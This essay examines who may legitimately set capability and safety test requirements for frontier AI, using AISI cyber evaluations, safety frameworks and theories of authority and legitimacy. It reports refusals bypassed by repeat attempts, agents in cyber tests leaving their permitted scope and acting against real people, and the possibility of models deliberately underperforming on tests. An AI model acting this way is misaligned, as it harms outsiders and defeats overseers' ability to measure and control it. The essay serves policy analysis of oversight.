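# Who Has Authority to Set Capability and Safety Test Requirements for AI Systems

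## What a test requirement contains

A test requirement for a product specifies what someone must test, how they must test it, what result counts as a failure, and what happens after a failure. Car makers and drug companies have worked under such rules for decades. For artificial intelligence the rules are recent, and it is still unsettled who gets to write them. The products here are general-purpose AI models, the large computer systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these models rather than programming each ability separately, and new abilities emerge during training. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) observes that developers therefore learn what a model can do only by testing it, and that testing sometimes fails to reveal an ability.

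Many developers have a safety framework, a published company policy for keeping catastrophic risks (biological weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control over the system) at a level the company considers acceptable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with such a framework in May 2025. Under such a framework, a bad test result can delay a release or oblige the company to add protections first.

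### Capability tests and safety tests

A capability test measures what a system can do when testers try hard to draw out its abilities. A safety test measures how a system behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests, blocking those requests with filters, and monitoring users.

Many of the best-documented examples come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation founded in 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on work with more than 30 advanced systems. In July 2026 AISI compared models that anyone can download with models that stay on their developers' servers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one of the downloadable models, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task, and that testers got round this with a small number of repeat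 attempts. They were measuring capability, so the refusals were only an obstacle, but a safety test would have recorded both the refusals and how little effort it took to overcome them as its findings.

Confusing capability tests with safety tests leads to mistakes in both directions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models that broke through the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could get the released product to do. Conversely, a model that refuses every harmful request may still be capable of carrying them out, and anyone who removes the refusals can use that capability. Removing them is often easy in downloadable models, so a good refusal score gives little assurance that those models are safe.

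A capability test can also reveal behaviour that nobody was looking for. OpenAI disclosed that AISI had contacted it on 3 August 2026 about a routine cyber evaluation in which models went outside the permitted scope. AISI had identified 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. The exercise was a contest to capture a hidden "flag", and a score based on captured flags doesn't record whether a model stayed within scope. Going outside it counts as a failure only if the test requirement says so.

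### Six decisions

Barnett and Thiergart divide the testing of an existing model into four steps. Evaluators list the ways the system could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for those harms, try to get the model to perform the tasks, and trigger some action if it succeeds. Turning these steps into a rule requires six decisions: which risk to test for, which task to use, how much effort to put into drawing out the model's ability, which result triggers action, what that action is, and who may change any of this later.

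A test requirement first has to specify which risks to test for, and that choice limits the rest of the requirement. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could perhaps justify their list of dangers from human misuse if they work with experts who know what attackers know. They are much less hopeful about AI systems that act on their own, because such a system might find a way to cause harm that no human had considered.

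Someone must then choose the task. Testers won't let a model attack a real company, so they use a proxy, a safer exercise that resembles a real attack. A proxy can support a claim of safety only if a system that fails it could not manage the real task either. That condition can easily fail to hold. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's "Cooling Tower", a simulation built around the kind of technology that runs industrial plants, but it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore warns against reading the failure as weakness at industrial attacks.

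Elicitation is the work testers do to get the best performance a system can give. They can let the model work for longer, give it better software tools, train it further on the task, or remove its tendency to refuse requests. Working time can be measured in tokens, which are fragments of text roughly the size of a short word. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute capped its short hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens each to keep results comparable over the years. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. Without it, success rates rose so high that AISI could no longer calculate its measure of progress. AISI allowed 100 million tokens in its larger simulations, and performance was still improving at that limit.

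A low cap on testing effort is sensible for tracking a trend, but not for clearing a model for release. How much effort is enough depends on the danger being tested for. To rule out misuse, testers need to try at least as hard as a capable attacker would. Barnett and Thiergart argue that to rule out harm by a system acting on its own, testers need to get close to the true limit of its ability, and the model might deliberately underperform. They see no way at present to show that testers have reached that limit. A company that would prefer a low score can also get one by not trying very hard, and an outsider who sees only the score is unlikely to notice.

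A threshold is the test result that triggers a stated consequence. Safety plans often set it below the dangerous level, at an ability expected to appear first, to leave time to react. This works only if that ability does appear first and the gap is long enough. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can yet show that either condition holds.

The consequence could be a published number, a delay, a stronger safeguard or a halt. Barnett and Thiergart want regulation that stops development if tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which seems right. But they also hold that nobody can currently justify several of those assumptions for autonomous systems. Read strictly, their rule would stop the most advanced development now, whatever the test scores. A legislature might want that, but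 it should understand this effect before adopting the rule.

The power to change the rule is easy to overlook. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents (models set to work on their own with software tools) in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people outside their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened internet access, added live monitoring, reconsidered the design of the tests, and resumed most of them around the start of October. The agents had been given internet access because a real attacker would have it, so restricting it made the tests safer but also changed what they measured. AISI could make that change because the tests were its own.

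### One test, several verdicts

"The Last Ones" is a simulated company network that AISI built to test models. An attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps to gain full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success shows that a model can attack small, poorly protected networks, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones.

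In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished all 32 steps of the test in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps. In May AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI published these counts without a pass mark, so whether the model failed the test, in the sense of showing a dangerous ability, depends on the threshold the reader applies.

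Both the April and May versions reach a threshold of "any success", but only the May version reaches a threshold of "at least half of attempts".

Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, the exact 95% interval for 3 successes in 10 is about 7% to 65%. The lower end is the true success rate at which a model would score 3 or more only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would score 3 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%. Both intervals contain 50%, so neither result settles whether the model would succeed more than half the time in the long run. A requirement therefore also has to state how to handle this uncertainty.

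| Threshold | April version, 3 of 10 | May version, 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | Reached | Reached |
| At least half of attempts | Not reached | Reached |
| At least 80% of attempts | Not reached | Not reached |
| Whole 95% interval above half | Not reached | Not reached |
| Any part of the 95% interval above half | Reached | Reached |

The last two rows both use a threshold of one half and differ only in how they treat uncertain results. With ten attempts, a rule that triggers action only when the whole interval is above one half requires nine successes, while a rule that triggers action unless the whole interval is below one half requires two. The 80% in the table is a threshold AISI uses elsewhere to estimate how long a task a model can reliably complete. AISI chose that figure too, and had earlier also used 50%.

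The strictness of an "any success" threshold depends on the number of attempts, so the threshold is incomplete until someone sets that number. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts, 65% in ten and 96% in thirty. Whoever sets the number of attempts therefore has a good deal of control over the result. The result also depends on whether the test counts steps or finishes. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, never finished but averaged 16 of the 32 steps, so it would be exactly at a threshold of half the steps.

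The version tested also matters. The difference between 3 and 6 successes in 10 attempts could be luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.37, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05. A real improvement is more believable because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI notes that a later version of a model can change the results without any new release. A rule that requires one test per named model would miss such changes.

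By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in 12 of 12 runs on Zero Energy, which has stronger security than The Last Ones, and GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A result of 12 out of 12 leads to the same verdict under every threshold in the table, at least for this task. The task itself is still open to dispute, because a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI had spent five months building the simulation, and models solved it the first time it was used, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A statute that named The Last Ones as the official test in April would have been out of date before the year ended.

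### Setting, running, judging and acting

Any test involves four roles: setting it, running it, judging what the result means, and acting on that judgement. Whoever sets the test makes most of the decisions above. One body can hold all four roles, as a developer usually does when it tests its own model under its own framework. AISI set and ran The Last Ones and interpreted the result, but Anthropic kept the decision about releasing the model. Expert testers can have influence without making that decision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that pre-release testing by AISI and its American counterpart found safety problems that developers then fixed.

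Several kinds of body share out these roles:

- Developers build the models, test them first, and decide on release unless a law takes that decision from them.
- Government institutes, such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, study and test models, largely by agreement with developers.
- Regulators apply a statute and can penalise those who break it.
- Standards bodies write technical norms, such as the information-security standard ISO 27001, which companies may adopt or a law may make binding.
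- Private evaluators test models with tasks of their own, as Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* does for OpenAI's model.

An outside auditor often does not set the test. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its own framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a company's framework requires extra safeguards once a model finishes The Last Ones in at least half of ten attempts. The model finishes three times, and the company releases it without them. A compliance reviewer can confirm that there were ten attempts, that the count is honest and that the company followed its rule. The reviewer may think that one success should have been enough to require the safeguards, but a compliance review does not cover that question.

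Illinois has put a version of this arrangement into law. The act, summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, requires large developers to write, publish and annually update their own frameworks and to undergo a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028 at the earliest. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines the developer's internal controls and compliance with the act, then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied". The auditor may also recommend improvements.

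Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have more freedom than this, including to define their own measures and criteria instead of validating methods the company has already picked. They also insist that an audit needs meaningful standards to audit against. An auditor who supplies those standards is setting the test as well as judging the results, and the company can reasonably ask what entitles the auditor to set it.

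## Authority, expertise and power

An auditor might argue that a company should accept its test by citing a statute, a contract, or a long record of being right. A good record doesn't entitle the auditor to require the test, as a statute can, but the two are easy to confuse because both are called "authority". *A Few Words on Authority* quotes Barden and Murphy's book *Law and Justice in Community* to distinguish the two meanings. A ruler is "in authority" when entitled to command, while a person is "an authority" when expert in a subject and worthy of belief. A biologist can be an authority on biological weapons without being in authority over any company.

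### Kinds of authority

Command is a recognised right to give orders, backed by sanctions. Suppose a legislature orders every large developer to test whether new models can help people make biological weapons, and fines those that refuse. An observer can find out whether developers recognise the legislature's right to give this order, and whether the fines hurt them financially, without deciding whether the legislature deserves to be obeyed.

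Practical authority is a moral notion. Someone who has it can give others a reason to act just by telling them to do something. When a developer's head of safety tells a team to stop a test run, the team has a reason to stop before anyone explains why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) describes such reasons as content-independent, because they come from the source of the directive and not from its merits. Such reasons have limits. A manager's instruction can override an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but perhaps not the objection that the assigned task is dangerous or immoral.

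Expert authority gives people a reason to believe something. AISI built the exercise The Last Ones and knows the field, so readers have reason to accept its estimate of how long the exercise would take a human expert. But the estimate doesn't oblige anyone to run a test or delay a release.

A body has delegated authority when someone with authority gives it part of that authority. If a statute requires developers to take whichever biological tests a named agency selects, the agency's choice is binding because of the statute. The agency couldn't use the same power to select tests for political bias.

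Contractual authority comes from the consent of the party bound by it. If a developer promises an outside tester not to release a model until the tester has reported, the tester can insist on the delay, but only from that developer and only while the contract runs. Failing to object is not always consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case from Lea Brilmayer in which a window washer swings into a boardroom and puts a proposal to the board. Nobody objects, but the board still hasn't agreed to anything, because he had no standing to make the proposal. A research group would be in much the same position if it published a test standard and announced that developers who didn't object within a month had accepted it.

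Power without authority can produce the same behaviour as all of these. A cloud company might threaten to switch off a developer's servers unless the developer runs a certain test, even though its contract gives it no right to switch them off. The developer would have an excellent reason to run the test, but the cloud company would have no right to demand it. In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, Owens observes that coercion and command both demand obedience, and argues that a person who obeys a binding command passes responsibility for complying to whoever gave it. By contrast, a developer that follows a tester's advice has still made its own decision about release and has to answer for it.

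### Raz's case for following someone else's judgement

It isn't obvious that practical authority can ever be justified. Robert Paul Wolff argued in 1970 that each person has a duty to act on their own moral judgement, and that anyone who obeys an order simply because it was given violates that duty. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential answer in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). His later article *The Problem of Authority* describes the puzzle as how anyone could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. Raz argues that a justified authority serves the people it directs, and sets out this view in three theses.

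According to the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. A developer already has reasons not to help strangers make weapons and to bring a useful product to market. An outside body that sets tests should base them on those reasons, not on a wish to sell its own testing software.

According to the normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that someone has authority over people is to show that those people would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to them if they accepted the authority's directives as binding than if they tried to work out the right action for themselves.

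Under the pre-emption thesis, a directive replaces some of a person's own reasons. It doesn't simply join them as one more thing to weigh.

Suppose a developer's biology team chooses its own tests and misses a third of the models that could help someone make a weapon. An outside body's tests miss one in ten, with no more false alarms and no greater delay. The developer would act better on its own reasons if it adopted the outside tests, so on Raz's account the outside body has practical authority over that developer on that subject.

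Now suppose the outside body requires the company to hold the release if the model succeeds in three of ten attempts. The model succeeds three times, and an engineer at the company thinks the tasks were a little too easy. The body considered difficulty when it set the threshold, so the engineer's opinion shouldn't reopen the question. If the company reconsidered every unwelcome result, it would again rely on the judgement that missed a third of dangerous models.

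Some philosophers find this irrational, because it tells people to ignore facts about the case in front of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz's main reply is that people should depart from a rule only in clear cases. For example, they could depart from a testing rule if the scoring program counted crashes as successes, but not because they felt the tasks were easy.

Raz gives bias and weak resolve as grounds for doubting one's own judgement, and a company with a release date is subject to both. But a developer knows its model better than any outside tester does, and may have better tools for drawing out its abilities. Either could therefore be the better judge, and someone has to compare them separately for each kind of test. An outside body could have authority over biological tests but not cyber tests, or over a weak developer but not a strong one. Raz accepts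 that authority can vary in this way, and for the same reason he doubts states' claim to authority over everyone on every subject.

Patchy authority is a problem for anyone who wants one test for a whole industry. *Authority and Expertise* similarly argues that citizens normally have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts, or else have reason to obey different ones. Part of the answer is coordination, which Raz considers a major factor in the legitimacy of political authorities. Results from five different tests are hard to compare, and a developer may be willing to test for longer only if its rivals do too. A common test-setter could solve both problems even if its test were slightly worse than the best developer's own, as long as developers had good reason to want a common test.

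### Being right and having a right

The standard objection to Raz is that being right more often doesn't create a right to rule. Himma (2007) makes this objection in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*. Himma also charges that Raz's account sets no substantive limits on what an authority may order. *The Limits of Razian Authority* (2012) rejects that charge and finds such limits in Raz's work, although it says he supplied them "reluctantly and equivocally".

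Stephen Darwall's counterexample to the normal justification thesis is harder to answer. A financial adviser tells a client how to invest, and the client would do better by following the instructions than by thinking the matter through. Under that thesis, the adviser seems to have authority. But a client who ignores the advice hasn't wronged the adviser, and the adviser has no standing to demand compliance, which Darwall thinks authority requires.

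In reply, Raz distinguishes a duty to do as someone directs from that person's right to have it done, and claims to have explained only the duty. He could also say that the adviser's recommendations about getting money are conditional and don't bind people, who may choose not to pursue it. And he allows that in some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. People should choose their own friends, for example, even if a team of government psychologists might choose better ones.

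The reply about conditional recommendations works much better for a bioweapons test than for an investment plan, because a developer can decide not to care about getting richer but can't decide not to care whether its product helps kill people. People also have an interest in choosing their own friends, and a company has little comparable interest in choosing its own tests. So on Raz's account, some developers probably have a duty to follow some outside tests.

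A developer that ignores the better test may be doing wrong, but that alone doesn't give the body that set the test the right to demand compliance or punish refusal.

Thomas Christiano raises another difficulty with a case adapted from Bernard Williams. George opposes the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would run it worse than any other candidate, so following their orders slows the production of weapons. He does better by his own reasons if he obeys, so the thesis seems to give the Nazis authority over him. To avoid this result, Nathan Adams would also require an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that comes with directing others. This requirement seems sensible for test-setters. If a body designed its tests to delay a competitor and they happened to catch dangerous models, developers would have reason to use the tests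 but not to accept the body's orders.

### "What makes you boss?"

The political philosopher David Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, attacks the step from expertise to authority directly. He means by authority the moral power to require or forbid actions through commands. His argument, laid out in steps, is this:

1. Some political decisions are better than others.
2. Some people know better than others what should be done.
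3. Authority needs a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. "Qualified" leaves out views that are crazy or vicious, such as the belief that one race may rule another.
4. Whichever group claims to be the experts, some people with qualified views could doubt the claim.
5. So knowing better is not enough to give anyone authority.

Estlund grants that expertise exists but denies that it settles who should rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. His example is religion. Even if one religion is true and its followers know best, unbelievers don't recognise those followers as experts, and the truth of the doctrine doesn't seem to license forcing it on unbelievers. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he makes the same point about giving economists or college graduates more say over the law. A doctor's right to operate comes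 mainly from the patient's consent rather than from expertise.

In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan answers that "because I know best", if true, is a much better reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that appealing to what people generally accept comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

Estlund can answer the complaint about numbers because he doesn't justify democracy by numbers alone. A coin flip would be fair, but nobody would accept laws made that way. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A mistaken verdict still binds people because trials have some tendency to get the answer right and people with very different views can accept the procedure. The suspicion of circularity is more troubling. A strict standard for qualified views will itself be controversial, and a loose one will allow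 so much disagreement that hardly any authority remains.

A narrower reply, suited to AI testing, is that the doubt in the fourth step is very plausible for experts on justice or God but less so for experts on measurement. A sceptical company can give a laboratory models whose abilities it already knows, hide which is which, and count the laboratory's mistakes. After enough trials, continued doubt starts to look unreasonable. The argument also concerns states and citizens, and a company's objection that a test will delay its product has less moral weight than a citizen's objection of conscience.

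Even so, a successful trial shows only that the laboratory knows how to measure something. Estlund's question about what makes it boss still needs an answer. He thinks there can be one, and says in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that he doesn't deny that legitimate bosses exist. A legislature that hires the laboratory and orders companies to use its test avoids the fallacy, because the order comes from the legislature.

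### A perfect laboratory and an empty ministry

A private laboratory could have a bioweapons test that is provably the best available, yet have no contract with any developer and no role in law. Conversely, a ministry could have full legal power to make developers take a test that fails three in ten models at random and so measures nothing.

Suppose 200 of every 1,000 models could help someone make a biological weapon. The laboratory's test catches 95% of those and wrongly fails 5% of the harmless ones.

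| | Laboratory's test | Ministry's test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 10 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Harmless models that pass | 760 of 800 | 560 of 800 |
| Share of passing models that are dangerous | 1.3% | 20% |

The laboratory deserves to be believed. Passing its test reduces the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 1.3%, and failing it raises the chance to about 83%. The ministry's test leaves the chance at 20% whatever the result.

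The laboratory still has no authority to require anyone to take its test. It may offer the test, publish its error rates, and warn the public about a developer that refuses to take it. If a developer's model fails the test, the developer should withhold the model because people could die, and the laboratory's wish that it do so gives it no additional reason.

Raz's account might go further and give the developer a duty to follow the laboratory's directions, depending on what the developer can know. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* discusses Raz's condition that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. A proof that only the laboratory can check wouldn't meet this condition.

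Estlund also argues that refusing to consent to an authority has no effect if the refusal is wrong, which could help the laboratory. If a neighbour who has helped you a great deal needs help cleaning a garage, and it would be wrong to refuse to work under the neighbour's direction, then you have a duty to follow those directions even if you refuse. A developer that turns away the only good bioweapons test may be in a similar position. But Estlund adds that the neighbour may not use force, so the developer would have a duty to follow the laboratory's directions, but the laboratory would have no power to enforce it.

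The ministry has the power of command and may legally require its test. It is less clear whether developers have a moral duty to take it. Raz's thesis gives them none, since a random result doesn't help them act better on the reasons that apply to them. Theorists who ground authority in democracy would look at where the ministry's power came from. Laws from a fair legislature can bind people who think them mistaken, and Estlund's jury analogy supports this when the errors come from a procedure that is usually better than chance. The analogy supports the ministry much less, since Estlund himself says that if trials decided guilt at random, it would be hard to see why anyone should heed the verdicts.

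A developer in this position should probably take the test, if it costs little, while arguing publicly for its repeal. It certainly shouldn't stop checking a model for dangers because the model passed. Out of every 1,000 models, 700 pass the ministry's test and receive an official certificate, and 140 of those 700 are dangerous.

### What expertise can settle

The table shows whether the test measures the risk and how well, which is a technical question. It doesn't show whether 1.3% is an acceptable chance of releasing a dangerous model, because that is a question of value.

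People can agree about every measurement and still disagree about whether to release a model, because they can weigh the possible harms differently. Let *p* be the chance that a model which passed is dangerous, *L* the harm from releasing a dangerous model, and *C* the loss from holding back a harmless one. The expected loss is *pL* from releasing and (1 − *p*)*C* from holding back, so holding back is better when *L*/*C* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. Among the models that pass the laboratory's test, 760 are harmless for every 10 that are dangerous, so the break-even ratio is 76. Someone who thinks releasing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as withholding a harmless one should release a model that passed, but someone who thinks it is 100 times as bad should hold it back.

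The formula also leaves out who gains and who loses. The developer and its customers would get much of the benefit of a release, but an attack could kill people who had never used the model. Adding all the gains and losses into one total is a moral choice that many people would reject.

The laboratory's skill doesn't extend to these questions. If two biologists disagree about whether a test predicts real danger, they can compare its predictions with what people manage to do under safe conditions, but no experiment will show whether the right ratio is 50 or 100. Some values may still be better than others. Estlund believes there are truths about justice and that some people see them more clearly, but people with qualified views disagree about who those people are, and a record of accurate testing doesn't identify them.

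Testers often answer part of the value question without noticing. For example, if they lower a threshold from five successes in ten attempts to two, they will catch more dangerous models but also delay more harmless ones. They could instead publish the error rates at several thresholds and leave the choice to a body with the authority to make it.

Sometimes the technical question has no settled answer either. Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern complex matters on which sufficiently robust expertise isn't available. Testing AI systems that act on their own may well be one of these matters, since Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can show a test has reached the limit of a model's ability. An honest expert can then at most say how uncertain the result is. Whether to release a model despite that uncertainty is again a question about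 acceptable risk.

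## How requirements gain legitimacy without command

Companies may take a laboratory's test if it is a good one, even when the laboratory has no power to require it. Carmakers design cars to do well in a private rating scheme, and American nuclear operators let inspectors from a private institute grade their plants. Neither the scheme nor the institute can ban a product or take away a licence, yet both have influenced their industries for decades. For AI, the questions are how a test-setter without legal powers could gain similar influence and whether it would deserve it.

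### Accepted, and deserving acceptance

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of "legitimate". An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. Ruling here means making rules and penalizing those who break them or rewarding those who follow them. Publishing a bad score penalizes the developer, so a test-setter can rule in this sense without any statute.

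A test-setter can have legitimacy in developers' eyes without having the expertise to justify it. Developers might accept an easy test from an industry group they fund and ignore a stricter one from a university group that has studied the danger far more carefully.

Philosophers who write about states usually hold that a legitimate state may use force and exclude rivals, and that its subjects have a duty to obey all its rules. Buchanan and Keohane think this standard is too demanding for institutions that don't use force. For such institutions, they require that the staff be justified in making rules and seeking compliance, and that the people addressed have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of a particular rule.

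They also argue that an institution can be legitimate without being the best possible one. Three developers might agree that one shared hacking test would be better than three separate ones, but each might prefer the test its own models do well on. If each supports only its favourite, there will be no shared test, so the developers need a standard by which all three can support a test that none of them ranks first.

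### Where acceptance comes from

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) identifies three forms of organisational legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from the audience's self-interest, as when a developer accepts a security test because banks buy more from companies that pass. Moral legitimacy comes from approval, as when the developer's staff think taking the test is right. Cognitive legitimacy comes from familiarity. The test makes sense to people, and they no longer imagine the industry without it.

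Acceptance based on self-interest can disappear the first time a profitable model fails a test. Acceptance based on habit lasts longer, but it also keeps bad tests in use. A hacking exercise that every new model solves could remain standard for years because everyone knows how to run it. All three of Suchman's forms of legitimacy, including moral legitimacy, describe how an audience sees an organisation, so an audience can approve of a test that doesn't work.

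Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who studies the European Union, distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from decisions that reflect what the governed want, and output legitimacy comes from decisions that solve their problems. Vivien Schmidt, who also studies the EU, adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the institution's decision-making is competent, open, accountable and responsive to outsiders. Schmidt argues that good results can partly make up for weak participation, and strong participation for poor results. In her view, a well-run process can't make up for the lack of either, but a corrupt or secretive one can undermine both input and output legitimacy.

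A private laboratory with the best available bioweapons test has a strong claim to output legitimacy, but almost none to input legitimacy because the people at risk had no say in what it tests for or how much danger it tolerates. The laboratory could improve its input legitimacy by consulting them, but consultation would not make a dangerous model safe if the test failed to detect it.

### Criteria for bodies that can't rely on a state

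Buchanan and Keohane had in mind organisations such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund, which issue rules but have no police to enforce them. They reject several simple accounts of what makes such a body legitimate. The consent of states isn't enough, because many states are themselves illegitimate. The consent of democratic states counts for more, but a weak country may join the WTO because staying out would be too damaging, which is hardly a free choice. And once power has passed from voters to governments to international officials, the voters may have little control over its use. Worldwide democracy can't be the standard either, because it would need a worldwide political community, which doesn't exist.

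What they propose instead keeps the continuing consent of democratic states as a presumption and adds three substantive criteria:

- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights.
- Comparative benefit: it must provide something useful that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better.
- Institutional integrity: its conduct must broadly match its own procedures and stated goals.

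Research shows that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending standards for countries with powerful patrons, which is an example of poor integrity. A test-setter that gave its largest funder extra attempts at a test would be guilty of a similar failure.

Outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these criteria, because insiders hold the information. Buchanan and Keohane therefore require the institution to produce reliable information and provide it in usable form to the people who hold the institution to account. The institution must also let outsiders challenge who those people are and what standards they apply, a much harder demand to meet. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. A body that answers only to the developers who pay for its tests would have the same defect.

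They treat a refusal to share information as evidence in itself, and compare it to a used-car seller's refusal to let a mechanic examine the car. They admit that openness has drawbacks. These could be serious in AI testing, since publishing a bioweapons test in full might help attackers and would help a developer that wanted to train its model to pass. A test-setter could still publish its error rates and its reasons, and let trusted outsiders inspect the tasks.

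Their standard needs adjusting for a private body, which has no member states. Bernstein (2015), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, notes that researchers raise the same concerns about private and mixed public-private schemes. Keohane later adapted the standard to places without strong governments or democratic publics. For AI tests, the nearest substitute for the consent of democratic states is probably that elected governments know about the scheme and remain free to overrule it.

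Put as questions for an AI test-setter, these theories come to something like this:

| Question | Where it comes from | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would developers still take the test if a bad result cost them sales? | Pragmatic legitimacy | They take it only because everyone passes |
| Do people approve of the test, or are they just used to it? | Moral and cognitive legitimacy | Nobody remembers why it includes these tasks |
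| Who had a say before the body chose the test? | Input legitimacy | Only the companies it tests |
| Does it catch dangerous models, and would another feasible test do much better? | Output legitimacy, comparative benefit | Nobody has measured its error rates |
| Does the body apply its rules equally to every company? | Institutional integrity | Large funders get extra attempts |
| Does the testing itself do serious wrong? | Minimal moral acceptability | It keeps harming outsiders and carries on |
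| Can outsiders see the methods, results and reasons? | Throughput legitimacy, reliable information | The body publishes only the word "passed" |
| Can people at risk challenge whom the body answers to? | Open terms of accountability | Only funders can |

Buchanan and Keohane say that an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger the more of the substantive criteria it meets, and they would tolerate an institution that fails to meet some of them if every alternative were worse. This seems sensible for AI testing at present, because a test with unknown error rates may be better than no test, as long as nobody presents a pass as proof of safety.

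### What makes companies comply

Developers could ignore a test-setter even if it had a good answer to every question in the table. Getting them to comply usually takes some further pressure.

The simplest arrangement is consent, where a developer signs a contract or joins an association and promises to take the test. Developers will promise to take a test that looks easy, and may leave when it becomes inconvenient. If leaving is hard, more of them will stay, but their consent means less. A small developer that joins because no bank will buy from non-members is in much the same position as the weak country at the WTO.

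A tester who can get hold of a product can publish test results without the developer's agreement. This works only if customers care about the results, understand them and can buy something else.

Companies also put pressure on each other when one company's failure hurts them all. This works best in a small industry whose leaders meet often, and works badly when companies benefit from a rival's failure.

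An insurer can charge less to companies that pass a test, but the discount will reflect only losses that the insurer would have to pay. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that does $50 billion of damage, and its insurance policy pays out at most $500 million. A testing programme that costs $2 million a year and halves the chance of the accident would prevent $25 million of expected damage a year, but it would save the insurer only $250,000. No insurer would offer a $2 million discount for that. Insurance can therefore encourage tests against ordinary losses but do very little to encourage tests against catastrophes that far exceed the policy limit.

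Large customers can refuse to buy untested products. A health service could require every supplier of medical AI to show results from a particular test, and suppliers who wanted the contract would comply. This power reaches only the companies that want the customer's money. Customers also tend to ask for tests of what might go wrong for them. A hospital has good reason to demand evidence that a model reads scans correctly, and less reason to demand evidence that the same model couldn't help someone attack a power station.

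Liability works through the fear of being sued. After an accident, a court may ask whether the company took reasonable care, and skipping a well-known test can count against it. Courts can even expect more care than is normal in an industry. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Liability is weak against disasters for roughly the same reason as insurance, since a company can't pay more than it has.

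Finally, a regulator can adopt a private test by writing it into a rule, or by accepting a pass as evidence of compliance, as some laws do with the work of standards bodies. The test then carries the regulator's authority, and the private body that wrote it may gain more power than anyone intended.

### The nuclear operators' institute

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the non-profit Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that same year. The presidential commission that investigated the accident influenced their decision. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes the result as "communitarian regulation". The title reflects the operators' motive, since another accident at any plant could threaten the business of every plant owner.

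INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. Because INPO wrote the chapter, it is better evidence of how the system is supposed to work than of how well it works.

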